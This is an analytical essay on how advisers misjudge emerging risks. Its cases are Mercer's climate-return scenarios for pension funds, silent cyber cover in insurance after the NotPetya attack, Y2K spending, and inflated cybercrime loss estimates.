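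These losses were not unusually low compared with published economic estimates. Keen quotes an estimate from the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, that about 4°C of warming may reduce global output by 10% to 23% by 2100. If investment values move in line with output, HESTA's figure is near the middle of that range. The case against HESTA's figure depends on whether the published estimates were too optimistic and on what the trustees were told about the uncertainty.

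### What happened when pension members asked questions

Several councils had to defend the results in public. In January 2023 a pensioners' group asked Derbyshire's pension committee how 3°C of warming could have a "relatively muted" effect on returns. The committee replied that the analysis came from Mercer, which it called a leading firm whose work was grounded in the latest scientific and economic research. In Cheshire, a member of the public asked which climate science studies supported the claim that the fund would suffer only a slight drag, and that committee also referred to Mercer's work. As Keen reports it, neither answer dealt with the physical damage the questioners had in mind.

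Keen, Campanale and colleagues (2024) add that British consultants' advice on climate risk is unregulated, even when the firm belongs to a regulated group. Trustees may assume that the firm's climate figures are reliable because of its other work. They must also by law take expert advice where they lack knowledge, which makes it awkward to replace the expert's number with their own view.

Mercer disclosed some of the relevant limits in its 2019 report, which said that its damage function left out tipping points and that coastal flooding accounted for most of the damage. These warnings were on page 79, while a summary of the returns was on page 10, so a trustee who read only the summary could easily miss them.

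### Mercer's defence and its newer model

Mercer told IPE, a magazine about pension investment, that Carbon Tracker's account was "incomplete, and therefore misleading" because it focused on older versions of Mercer's model. Mercer had since developed a new model with Ortec Finance, a Dutch company, and said that its scenarios were just one input for investors. Shropshire's pension fund also replied that the figures in the report were three years old (IPE's *Shropshire pension fund set on climate engagement*).

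The new model produced much larger losses. In Shropshire's 2020 results, 4°C of warming cost 0.1% a year by 2050. In its 2022 results, the cost was about 1% a year by the early 2060s, according to Carbon Tracker. The dates differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the later date is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase. A loss of 1% every year for 40 years would leave a fund about a third smaller.

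Carbon Tracker replied that the new model still relied on the same flawed economics, because it projected that returns would remain positive at 4°C of warming. Positive returns do not prove this, since an economy can be badly damaged and still grow over several decades. *Planetary Solvency on the Balance Sheet* (Solem, Hysa and Jespersen, 2026) reports that Ortec's own scenario tool includes some tipping points and damage that accelerates with temperature. If Mercer's new model shares these features, its economic assumptions have changed considerably. Carbon Tracker could not check whether it does, because Mercer and other consultants had urged the funds to withhold the models and most of the results.

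Mercer seems to have been willing to give clients worse news once its improved model projected worse outcomes. The improvement does not excuse the earlier advice, which trustees had already passed on to their members.

Consultants can also say that they relied on peer-reviewed research. Keen calls it "entirely reasonable" for advisers and trustees to trust papers that academic referees have approved, and blames the referees, who were economists judging claims about the climate. But Rebonato blames the consultants for failing to keep up with the economic literature.

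Rebonato's argument is the stronger one, at least for Mercer's 2019 report. Peer-reviewed journals had published high estimates as well as low ones, and Mercer plotted its damage function beside four others, including Weitzman's. The firm therefore knew how much the estimates differed when it gave returns to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point. For example, it estimated that a "sustainable" version of the growth portfolio would do 0.01 percentage points better at 4°C. Mercer put its disclaimers about uncertainty in the fine print, and Rebonato found that the 2019 report contained less information about uncertainty than the 2015 one. Whether or not its central estimate was too low, Mercer understated the risk by presenting the loss as far more certain than the evidence allowed.

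Rebonato's explanation for the low figures is less convincing. Rebonato suspects that the consultants used an outdated version of DICE but does not show that they did. Keen reports that Mercer created its own damage function for the 2019 report, and that this function gave the highest losses at 2°C of the five compared. An annual figure of 0.18%, or 13% by 2100, also implies much more damage than the 3.8% in the old DICE formula. The loss probably looked trivial more because of how Mercer presented it than because of DICE.

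### How far the critics agree

Economists disagree widely about climate damage. A 2021 survey by Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan drew responses from 738 economists who had published on climate change. Their median estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2075 was 5% of world output, more than double the figure from the old DICE formula. The mean was 8.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. A consultant reporting this honestly would have had to give a wide range.

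Keen thinks the survey shows how far economists are from climate scientists, some of whom describe warming above 5°C as a possible threat to human existence. Rebonato denies that economists think alike and doubts that climate scientists are better at estimating economic losses. As a warning, Rebonato cites a bet in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that five raw materials would become more expensive over ten years, and lost to the economist Julian Simon on all five. One bet about metals is weak evidence about climate damage, but knowing how much ice will melt is not enough to estimate what companies will earn.

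In 2023 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, joined the critics with *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, written with the University of Exeter. The paper found that the results of models used in finance were far too benign and sometimes implausible. Its lead author, Sandy Trust, compared the models to one of the Titanic hitting an iceberg that excludes the possibility of the ship sinking. Actuaries themselves advise pension funds, so the warning came from within the advisory professions, and consultants could hardly have missed it.

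In 2025 the actuaries and Exeter researchers went further and warned that unchecked climate change could halve global output between 2070 and 2090. Solem and colleagues still cited this warning in April 2026 as a reason for Danish pension funds to question their models. But the warning gives trustees little idea of how likely such a loss is. Rebonato objects to advice such as "climate damages could be as high as" for this reason, and argues that investors need at least rough probabilities. A fund that prepares for the worst by holding cash may earn too little to pay its pensions.

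The same problem affects a damage function that the 2023 report discusses. Tim Lenton, a climate scientist at Exeter, proposed starting from a temperature at which the economy loses everything, such as 5°C or 6°C, and working backwards. This can help a fund plan for a disaster, but the size of the loss is an assumption.

The criticisms are also not fully independent of one another. Lenton co-wrote the actuaries' report, refereed Keen's report for Carbon Tracker and wrote the 2024 paper with Keen. Rebonato's agreement counts for more because he rejects much of their argument and still concludes that consultants served the trustees poorly. Rebonato and Melin (2025) later reported in *The (significantly) underestimated financial costs of climate change* that global shares could lose more than 40% of their value if governments do nothing to control climate change.

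### Danish funds and a shared supplier

Pension funds can end up using a weak model even without a traditional consultant. Solem and colleagues found that Danish funds rely heavily on a model from MSCI, an American financial data company. Some of its results suggested that higher temperatures would do limited harm to the funds' investments, which several funds told the researchers they found surprising. These funds could see that the results might be wrong, but they had no better model to replace it with.

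Earlier versions of MSCI's model added up the risks to individual companies, which makes it easy to miss damage to the economy as a whole. For example, a flood model can include the cost of repairing a supermarket but leave out the sales lost because its customers have lost their jobs. Norway's oil fund, one of the world's largest investors, built its own model of the whole economy and estimated much larger losses than the earlier MSCI model had.

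MSCI's model also discounts future losses to their present value. At a rate of 5%, £100 of damage in 50 years counts as less than £9 today. This is normal when valuing an investment, but a trustee who has to pay pensions in 50 years also needs to know the undiscounted loss.

Keen and colleagues criticise the Norwegian fund too, because in its 2021 report its shareholdings lost less value in a scenario with 3°C of warming than in scenarios with less warming. The passage they quote appears to cover only transition risk, the cost of new climate policies and technologies. That cost should be lower when governments do less about climate change, so the result doesn't show that the fund thought a hotter world would be safer.

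### The withdrawn estimate in central banks' scenarios

Inherited models can also exaggerate a risk. *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, appeared in *Nature* in April 2024. They estimated that past emissions had already committed the world to an income 19% lower by about 2050 than it would be without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the paper's damage function into the scenarios it released that November. Banks and investors around the world use these scenarios.

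Three other economists, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, then found that the result depended heavily on faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. The Potsdam researchers corrected the data and changed their method, which widened the likely range of losses by mid-century to between 6% and 31%. They judged these changes too large for a correction, and the paper was retracted in December 2025.

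By then the estimate had spread to MSCI, which had updated its model with the central banks' new scenarios, partly to answer the complaint that the model underestimated physical damage. Danish funds that adopted the update may therefore have replaced a figure that was too low with one that was too high, and the second error would have been as hard for them to spot as the first.

The retraction weakens the idea that the newest and most alarming estimate is the safest one to use. It does not show that the old DICE formula was right, because a loss of 23% by 2100 is still severe and the revised range for 2050 reaches slightly higher than the original one. The other economists found the mistake because they had the data and could repeat the calculation. Nobody outside Mercer and its clients could check in this way most of the scenarios that local pension funds received.

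### Fees or shared ignorance?

Consultants' fees give them little reason to play down climate change. Mercer's *TCFD Entity Report (UK)* (2026) lists growing demand for climate advice as a business opportunity and challenges to that advice as a commercial and legal risk.

Mercer's publicity was often alarming. An investor network responded to the firm's 2011 report by saying that no prudent investor could disregard "a risk as great as 10 percent", according to 3BL Media. In 2015 Mercer warned that the coal industry could lose between 18% and 74% by 2050 (Stewart 2015, *Mercer issues stark warning on climate change*). These warnings mainly concerned losses in some industries as the world gives up fossil fuels. Mercer was much less alarming about the damage a hotter world would do to a whole portfolio, where it relied most on economists' damage functions.

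Organisations without clients to please produced similar figures. In 2020 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, put the average loss in the value of financial assets at 2.9% to 9.7% with about 4°C of warming. According to Keen, the Board's sources included studies that used DICE. This shows that low estimates can spread even when no one is paying for them, but because the figures share a source, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

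Pay might still affect the advice in less obvious ways. A fund that wants a climate report mainly to satisfy a regulator has little reason to pay for a thorough one, and trustees may prefer a consultant whose results do not force them to change their investments. Carbon Tracker's evidence cannot test this, because it does not show which consultants the funds rejected or what those consultants would have told them. Consultants may also keep their models secret only to stop competitors from copying them.

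Shared ignorance explains the low estimates better than fees do, but it does not explain the false precision, because Mercer had seen how widely the estimates varied. Clients may have encouraged that precision even if they were not looking for good news. Rebonato notes that busy decision-makers often ask for a single number, and a consultant who gives a range of 4% to 50% may seem not to have done the work.

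## Cyber losses hidden in ordinary insurance policies

Mercer's clients at least received a figure for climate damage, though it was far too precise. A company that insured its factories in 2015 often could not tell whether it would have a valid claim if malware shut them down, because its property policy did not mention cyberattacks. This is known as silent cover.

### How a property policy can cover malware

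Some property policies list the causes of loss they cover. An "all risks" policy works the other way round and covers every cause that it does not exclude, so it can cover malware even if nobody had malware in mind when writing it. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), set out the legal steps:

1. The client has to show a loss of the kind the policy insures, usually physical loss or damage to property.
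2. The insurer then has to pay unless it can prove that an exclusion applies.
3. Courts read exclusions narrowly. If the wording can bear two meanings, they choose the one that favours the client.

Marsh's *Recent Clarifications in Traditional Insurance Lines* (2020), a set of slides for clients, gives the example of malware that scrambles the data in an industrial controller and starts a fire. Fire is physical damage, so the insurer has to pay if the policy has no exclusion for malware. Coverage is less clear when malware wipes a company's computers without damaging the machines, because it depends on whether the policy treats lost data as physical damage, as some policies do.

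Malware is a greater threat to insurers than ordinary fires because it can hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 factories for up to £10 million each, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of burning down. The insurer expects about five fires a year, costing £50 million, and will almost never see more than 15. Now add a 1% chance each year that one piece of malware causes a full loss at 100 of the factories. This raises the average annual cost by only £10 million, but the loss would come as a single £1 billion bill about once a century. An insurer that set its prices from recent claims would probably charge nothing for this risk.

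### Why nobody pressed for clearer wording

An insurer that excluded cyberattacks when its rivals did not ran a realistic risk of losing clients. The broker Willis Towers Watson reported in 2018 that competition was limiting how far insurers could change their cover or prices. In *The Noise About Silent Cyber Insurance Coverage* (2020), the law firm Covington, which also represented Merck, advised companies to resist new cyber exclusions and consider leaving any insurer that insisted on one.

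Brokers had little reason to raise the subject with insurers, because clients hire them to find broad cover at a low price. If a broker asked whether a policy covered malware, the insurer might add an exclusion.

Clients paid nothing extra for silent cover, so they gained from leaving the wording alone. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of winning a disputed claim for £100 million. Ignoring legal costs, its silent cover is worth £60 million on average after an attack, while an exclusion would leave it with nothing. The company is better off with the unclear policy as long as its directors know about the 40% chance of losing. If they count on the full £100 million, they may keep too little cash in reserve or not buy a separate cyber policy. A broker who left the wording alone may or may not have understated the risk, depending on what the broker told the client.

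### What the insurance regulator found

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, met insurers, brokers, consultancies and technology firms between October 2015 and June 2016 to discuss cyber insurance. Moulder (2016) reported the results in *Cyber underwriting risk*, a letter to insurers' chief executives. Almost everyone agreed that silent cover could lead to large losses, but most insurers had no robust way of measuring or managing them. Property underwriters knew that an attack could cause losses across many policies, yet they rarely excluded the risk and had thought too little about how to price it. Aviation underwriters used no exclusions and argued that the risk was "zero or minimal", which Moulder found concerning. The same was true of motor insurance.

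The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) then proposed rules for managing the risk. Its *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) summarises the 13 responses. Four respondents objected to the word "silent" because it might create ambiguity in later lawsuits, so the PRA adopted "non-affirmative". Others said they had too little data to test themselves against a loss expected once in 200 years. The PRA refused to relax that requirement because it said insurers should be able to quantify the risks they take. It also said that many boards had failed to manage cyber underwriting risk.

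In a follow-up survey in May 2018, insurers' estimates of their silent exposure on property, marine, aviation and transport policies still ranged from zero to the full policy limits, according to *Cyber underwriting risk*, a second letter to chief executives (Sweeney, 2019). Some insurers had sold different kinds of policies or added stronger exclusions, but Sweeney thought much of the gap reflected how they perceived the risk. Insurers also now named motor as one of the lines with the largest silent exposure, less than two years after the PRA had criticised motor underwriters for seeing little danger.

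Insurers did agree that their exposure on energy policies was low, mainly because those policies used a standard cyber exclusion called CL380. They could therefore have tried similar wording in other policies. They told the PRA that the main obstacles to managing cyber risk were challenging market conditions, "broker pressure", and a lack of past data, models and expertise.

The evidence against insurers is strong because it comes from their own answers to a regulator with access to their staff and records. Insurers' mistakes with their own money suggest that a whole industry can underestimate a new risk without a conflict of interest, though these mistakes are not examples of bad advice.

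Only two words in the two letters are evidence against brokers. Sweeney does not say what the brokers had done or how many insurers complained about them, and an insurer explaining its slow progress to a regulator has a reason to blame someone else.

### The NotPetya attack

The large silent loss that the PRA had warned about came on 27 June 2017. By mid-April that year, attackers had broken into the systems of the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine used to send tax and invoice data to the government. They hid a backdoor to customers' networks in the program's updates, then used it to spread malware now known as NotPetya. The malware encrypted files, left computers unusable and displayed a ransom demand.

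The American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that downloaded the updates automatically. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers around the world within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes. The total eventually passed 40,000, and the attack disrupted the company's factories, research and sales. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the largest oil producer. Garrie and Rosen (2019) cite a US Department of Homeland Security estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion of damage.

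Evans (2018) reported in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* that Property Claim Services, which estimates insured losses, put insurers' share of the Petya losses at more than $3 billion by November 2018. About 90% of that came from silent cover, mostly property policies that also paid for lost income. Merck accounted for $2 billion of the total, and three other companies for most of the rest.

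The estimate for Merck looks high. Its silent part, $1.75 billion, equals the combined limit of Merck's property policies, but Merck claimed $1.4 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Using the smaller figure would reduce the industry's loss to about $2.7 billion and leave the silent share at nearly 90%. That share is less informative than it seems, because it depends so heavily on one company's insurance.

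The word "silent" does not fit these policies very well either, because the insurers had agreed in writing to cover some malware. Merck's policies stated that physical loss included the corruption of computer data. The snack company Mondelez, which also suffered heavy losses, had a policy that covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code", according to Ferland's *Cyber Insurance*. The policies left unclear whether an old exclusion for war applied to an attack by government hackers.

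### Whether NotPetya was an act of war

The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and Russia denied it. In August 2018, most of Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. They conceded that the attack might not have been warlike but argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will.

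A trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge wrote that both sides knew cyberattacks, including attacks by governments, had become more common, yet the insurers "did nothing to change the language". The appeal court agreed with the result in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and found no earlier case in which a court had applied similar wording outside a war or a concerted military operation. It did not need to decide who had carried out the attack.

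The insurers' argument was stronger economically than legally. War exclusions exist because a war can cause enormous losses that insurers cannot estimate in advance, and much the same is true of malware that spreads to 64 countries. But insurers could have excluded such an attack explicitly, and a client could not have guessed that a clause with 1950s wording was meant to do so.

Eight insurers were still contesting about $700 million when the appeal court ruled. They settled with Merck in January 2024 on confidential terms, shortly before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). That court therefore never decided whether the war exclusion applied.

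Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. NotPetya permanently disabled 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 of its laptops, and the company claimed more than $100 million. According to Mondelez, Zurich refused to pay, then withdrew its refusal and promised a partial payment of $10 million, but never paid it. Mondelez sued in October 2018 and settled in 2022, so no court ruled on its policy.

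Brokers took the clients' side. Marsh's *NotPetya Was Not Cyber "War"* (2018) appeared in the same month that most of Merck's insurers refused to pay. Marsh proposed to judge an attack by three things:

- Its effects: a warlike attack should cause casualties or wreckage comparable to a military use of force, not just financial losses.
- Its victims: the best-known victims of NotPetya made medicines, biscuits and disinfectants, or delivered parcels, far from any battlefield.
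- Its purpose: the attack came just before a Ukrainian national holiday and looked to Marsh more like propaganda than an attempt at coercion or conquest.

The paper was about separate cyber policies, which often contain the same exclusion. Marsh sells those policies, and companies would have less reason to buy them if a government's involvement could cancel the cover. But the New Jersey courts later took a similar view of property policies, so Marsh's reading of the law was at least reasonable. Marsh also does not seem to have hidden the problem, since it told readers that the exclusion was unclear and asked insurers to reword it.

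Its confidence could still have misled a client about how soon the money would arrive. Merck had a strong legal case, but it took six and a half years to settle with the last of its insurers, and a smaller company could have gone bankrupt in that time.

### How long the alarm lasted

Willis Re, the reinsurance arm of Willis Towers Watson, asked insurance professionals every year from 2017 to 2019 how many silent cyber claims they expected. The first survey took place before WannaCry and NotPetya, two large malware attacks in 2017. The table shows the share who expected more than one cyber claim for every 100 other claims over the next 12 months. "Other liability" means claims by third parties, but the 2017 survey excluded car accidents from this category.

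| Survey | People surveyed | Property | Other liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, before the attacks | Nearly 750 | 47% | 35% |
| 2018 | Nearly 700 | 62% | 62% |
| 2019 | More than 600 | About 36% | Between 35% and 62% |

In *Silent cyber risk outlook* (Dagostino and Synnott, 2017), the typical expert expected silent cyber cover to add a minor cost to property insurance, but a minority expected a serious one. The median answer for property in 2017 was one cyber claim per 100 others, while the mean was 7.4. If an insurer pays out 60p in claims for every £1 of premium, silent cover would add 0.6p using the median and 4.4p using the mean.

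Two years after NotPetya, concern about cyber losses under property policies was lower than before the attack. *Re/insurers' silent cyber concerns ease in 2019, finds Willis Re survey* (Sheehan, 2019) reports two possible explanations from Willis Re. Insurers may have reduced their exposure, particularly on property policies, or they may have relaxed because no attack on that scale had happened in the previous year.

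Either could explain why concern about property fell further than concern about liability. Insurers had done more to limit property cover, but 2018 also had large data breaches, which lead to liability claims, and no high-profile malware attack of the kind that damages a company's own systems. The PRA weakened the first explanation in January 2019, when it wrote to insurers that they still had a lot to do. Even as concern fell overall, the share who expected as many cyber claims as all other property claims combined rose from 1% to 1.9%, according to Actuarial Post's *Silent cyber claims outlook decline across insurance lines*.

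If recent news caused most of the swing, the profession's estimates would have been too low before an attack, or too high after one, regardless of who paid for them. But the surveys covered only the next 12 months and may not have included the same people each year. They also combine insurers' and brokers' views.

### What brokers told their clients

Brokers were warning companies about cyber risk before the PRA began its review. Marsh's *UK Cyber Security*, written with the British government and published in March 2015, reported that 52% of chief executives believed they had cyber cover when fewer than 10% did. It attributed this gap to policies that sometimes included cyberattacks and sometimes excluded them, and proposed that brokers give each board a formal statement of how complete its cover was. It also warned that one attack could cause losses at many companies, and put the largest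 realistic global loss at about £20 billion.

The 52% figure is doubtful because the same report says that 52% of business leaders did not know that insurance could cover cyber risk at all, and the two figures can hardly describe the same group. If the "fewer than 10%" counted only policies that expressly covered cyber risk, some of the executives who were supposedly mistaken about being covered may have been right, because their property policies would have paid for part of the damage.

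Marsh also stood to gain from the warning, because it could earn commission on cyber policies sold to worried companies. But the report described the unclear wording accurately two years before NotPetya, and Marsh's self-interest didn't make that description less useful to clients.

When insurers began to exclude cyberattacks from ordinary policies, Marsh helped clients resist. In slides from 2020, it complained of "overbroad" exclusions and listed rejecting the exclusion as one of four options. Marsh also warned that insurers at Lloyd's of London could not agree to remove the exclusion, that rejecting it would probably leave the client with fewer willing insurers, and that policies to fill the gap tended to be expensive. Marsh's *Cyber Coverage in Property and Casualty Insurance Programmes* encouraged companies to contact their brokers early to negotiate the broadest cover for the best price.

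This was probably the "broker pressure" that insurers had complained about, and it is what clients pay brokers to do. It is also evidence against the suspicion that profit-based commissions stop brokers from pushing for broad cover, since these brokers pushed for wording that was likely to cost insurers money.

But the pressure also helped to keep policies unclear. A broker who defended the wording and explained the doubt served the client well, while one who let the client assume that the policy would pay understated the risk. Published papers cannot show which was more common, because most advice is private. Some brokers may not have known enough to explain the doubt. Leader's Edge (2020), an insurance magazine, reported that there were so many overlapping cyber products and wordings that even brokers found it extraordinarily difficult to understand what cover was available.

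### Lloyd's requires insurers to affirm or exclude

Lloyd's, the London market in which many insurers share large risks, ended the stalemate by imposing the same rule on all of them. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) announced that every policy would have to either grant cyber cover or exclude it. The rule applied from 1 January 2020 to policies on the client's own property, and in stages up to July 2021 to liability insurance and reinsurance. An insurer no longer had to fear losing a client to another Lloyd's insurer whose policies didn't mention cyber losses, although insurers outside Lloyd's could still offer such policies.

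Lloyd's let insurers either cover cyber losses or exclude them, and many excluded them. Some of the new exclusions were broad, and Marsh objected that they could remove cover for any loss in which technology had played some part, which in a modern factory might mean almost any loss. If hackers overheated a building's heating system and it exploded, a property policy with a broad exclusion would not pay for the building. Separate cyber policies offered little cover for physical damage, so a company could buy both policies and still have to rebuild at its own expense.

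Brokers had an obvious reason to complain, but an insurer made a similar criticism. Insurance Age's *Biba 2021* (2021) reports that David Williams, a managing director at Axa UK, called some of the changes too "broad brush" and said they had unintended consequences for customers.

A broad exclusion can be bad value without understating the risk, because a client who reads it knows who bears that risk. Lloyd's made unclear contracts clearer partly by moving cyber losses to clients. This made it more important for brokers to point out the new gaps in cover, and at least one broker, Marsh, did so.

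### The dispute over state-backed attacks

In August 2022 Lloyd's announced that separate cyber policies would have to exclude war and state-backed cyberattacks from 31 March 2023. Insurers had been slow to adopt optional model clauses for these exclusions, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*.

The British Insurance Brokers' Association planned to oppose the change. John Pennick, who chaired its cyber group, told Frost in *Lloyd's cyber mandate poses big concerns for brokers* that the change could undermine confidence in a young market and put off companies considering cover. Brokers would then lose sales. Pennick also worried about brokers' reputations if a big attack turned out to be excluded and they had not warned clients, which gives them a good reason to be frank.

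Pennick's practical objection was that when a victim needs help, nobody may know who carried out the attack. After NotPetya, for example, more than six months passed before the Washington Post reported, in January 2018, that the CIA had concluded the Russian military was responsible. A company facing a ransom demand could go bankrupt in that time. An exclusion that depends on the attacker's identity therefore leaves some of the old uncertainty, even though the policy now mentions the risk.

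Lawyers for policyholders complained that insurers outside this rule were also widening their exclusions. Wallan and Chamberlain (2023) cite Chubb, one of the groups Merck had sued, which added "Malicious Computer Act(s)" to its war exclusion. They argue that the new wording could remove most of the cover a client thinks it is buying. They represent the clients' side in such disputes, but their warning is sensible for any company that bought a policy because of its title.

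### Unclear advice to small businesses

Merck could afford years of litigation, but a small business depends much more on its broker to explain what a policy covers. The UK Government's *Insuring Resilience* (2025) is one of the few attempts to ask such businesses about the advice they received. The accountancy and consulting firm Grant Thornton sent a survey to 9,000 small and medium-sized businesses in its own database and received 104 replies.

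Of these 104 businesses, 36 had no cyber insurance and could select more than one reason why. About 11 of them (31%) selected unclear or limited advice from brokers. Slightly more cited the cost, and 28% thought the insurance unnecessary. Even if the 36 had been a random sample, the true share citing brokers' advice could be anywhere from about 18% to 47%. The sample was not random, because barely 1% of those contacted replied, and people with a complaint may have been more willing to answer a long survey.

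Of all 104 businesses, only 8% found the information from insurers and brokers very clear, and another 43% found it somewhat clear. Grant Thornton also interviewed six people from insurers and brokers, most of whom agreed that brokers spent too little time explaining the benefits of cyber insurance. Their view is more telling than the survey result because some of them worked in broking themselves. Neither result shows that brokers told anyone the risk was small. Of the 68 businesses that had cyber insurance, 76% had taken advice from a broker, and some gave the broker's recommendation as a reason for buying it.

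## Cases in which advisers overstated a risk

Some advisers earn more when their clients are worried. In the late 1990s, consultants warned companies that their computers might fail at the turn of the century, and charged them for finding and repairing the fault. Security companies later published very large estimates of the cost of cybercrime while selling protection against it. If such exaggeration is common, then at most some kinds of adviser systematically understate emerging risks.

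### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved storage by writing years with two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. People feared that thousands of these faults would occur at once and bring down power, water and banking. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, lists dozens of failures, most of them minor. In one, a payroll program at a Berlin opera house treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy.

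Governments and companies spent heavily to prevent Year 2000 computer failures. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, while Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives worldwide estimates ranging from $320 billion to $500 billion.

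Gartner had earlier put the cost of repairs at $600 billion. *Is the Price Right?* (Washington Technology, 1996) ridiculed this as roughly $2,000 for every American. The comparison was unfair because the estimate covered the whole world, which went on to spend at least half that much. But a spending forecast can help make itself true, because executives who read that everyone else will spend heavily may approve a large budget, whatever the danger.

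Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's international year 2000 services, so he had good reason to defend the industry. He thinks the threat was real but admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated it to sell equipment and services. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock. Consultants often recommended a new system over a repair because it was more profitable.

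Auditors added to the pressure. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients to get their essential systems certified so that they could approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business. Such a demand can annoy a client, but some of the firms, including Deloitte, also sold the repairs.

### Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

Few serious computer failures occurred on 1 January 2000. Either the Y2K repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary, and the small number of failures alone is not enough to tell which.

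Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had expressed similar doubts in newspaper columns before 2000. Part of his evidence comes from countries that did little to prepare. Italy had only minor trouble, although its official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and a British business group advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year.

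Italy is a less convincing example than it looks. It still spent about $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, about half the $195 spent in the United States, according to figures Thomas quotes. Late starters also got more for their money. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but automated tools later cut this to a few pennies, and by then suppliers had already corrected much of the software. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited too. It probably could have, but if every country had waited, nobody would have paid for the tools.

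Another of Quiggin's arguments uses only evidence from before 2000, which makes it a fairer test of the advice. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999 and 65% in 2000. Quiggin knew of no failures of critical systems in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

The true risk could have been higher than the best estimate, however. Even if the true average for 1999 had been three critical failures, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and the matching average for 2000 would be between five and six. This calculation assumes that failures were independent, but the main fear was that many systems would fail together. Companies had also repaired many systems by then. Still, a quiet 1999 was a good reason to lower the estimate.

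Forecasts for embedded chips, which control equipment such as lifts and pumps, were too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The earlier forecast may have been an honest mistake based on too little testing, but an adviser who still quoted it in December 1999 was overstating the risk.

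Other tests found faults that were worth repairing. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operators set the computers to 1 January 2000, and Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests because of a fault that nobody caught in time.

The research firm IDC estimated that organisations worldwide had overspent on Y2K by $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* This is less than a quarter of the $320 billion that IDC estimated was spent in total, so IDC and Quiggin disagree about whether most of the money was wasted.

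Barton reports in *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* that the chairman of New Zealand's year 2000 commission objected that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on technology. He compared complaints about Y2K spending to regretting a fire insurance premium because the house did not burn down. However, insurers have enough records of fires to check whether a premium is too high.

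The Senate committee judged the spending justified, though its members had spent nearly two years urging companies to act. Quiggin, writing 25 years later, notes in *Y2K* that researchers have published almost no serious peer-reviewed work on the size of the threat or what cheaper responses would have achieved. Thomas's admission is good evidence that some advisers exaggerated, but nobody knows by how much.

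Quiggin thinks that sellers amplified an existing worry, but that fear of blame mattered more. A manager who proposed repairing systems only when they failed would gain little by being right and could be sued if something went wrong. A manager who overspent could say that the repairs had prevented a disaster. Fear of blame can make people exaggerate a risk even if they have nothing to sell.

### How a few answers inflate cybercrime estimates

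To estimate national losses from a survey, researchers multiply each answer by the number of people it represents. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, consider a survey of 1,000 people in a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one unchecked claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national estimate. False answers don't cancel out, because a person can exaggerate a loss without limit but cannot report less than zero.

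The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 2% of the 1,000 people are victims, the estimate depends on 20 people's answers. If their losses are as unequal as American wealth, one of them accounts for about half the total. Victims may also be more likely to respond, and if they are five times as likely, the survey will overstate the share of victims about fivefold.

This fragility has affected official figures. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, discarded two of nearly 5,000 answers. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to its $15.6 billion estimate.

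Surveys can also underestimate losses when a few victims bear most of them, because a small sample will often miss those victims. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, raise this problem with a British government survey that collected costs from fewer than 80 large businesses. Repeated small surveys would therefore tend to produce many low estimates and a few enormous ones, which a company seeking publicity can quote.

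Security companies have a reason to want high estimates of cybercrime losses. In 2009 McAfee, which sells antivirus software, put worldwide losses from cybercrime at $1 trillion. According to SecurityWeek, its spokesman later explained that the company had multiplied the average loss per company by the number of similar companies. One of the university researchers whom McAfee credited with analysing the data was "kind of appalled" by the figure, according to Peter Maass's investigation for ProPublica.

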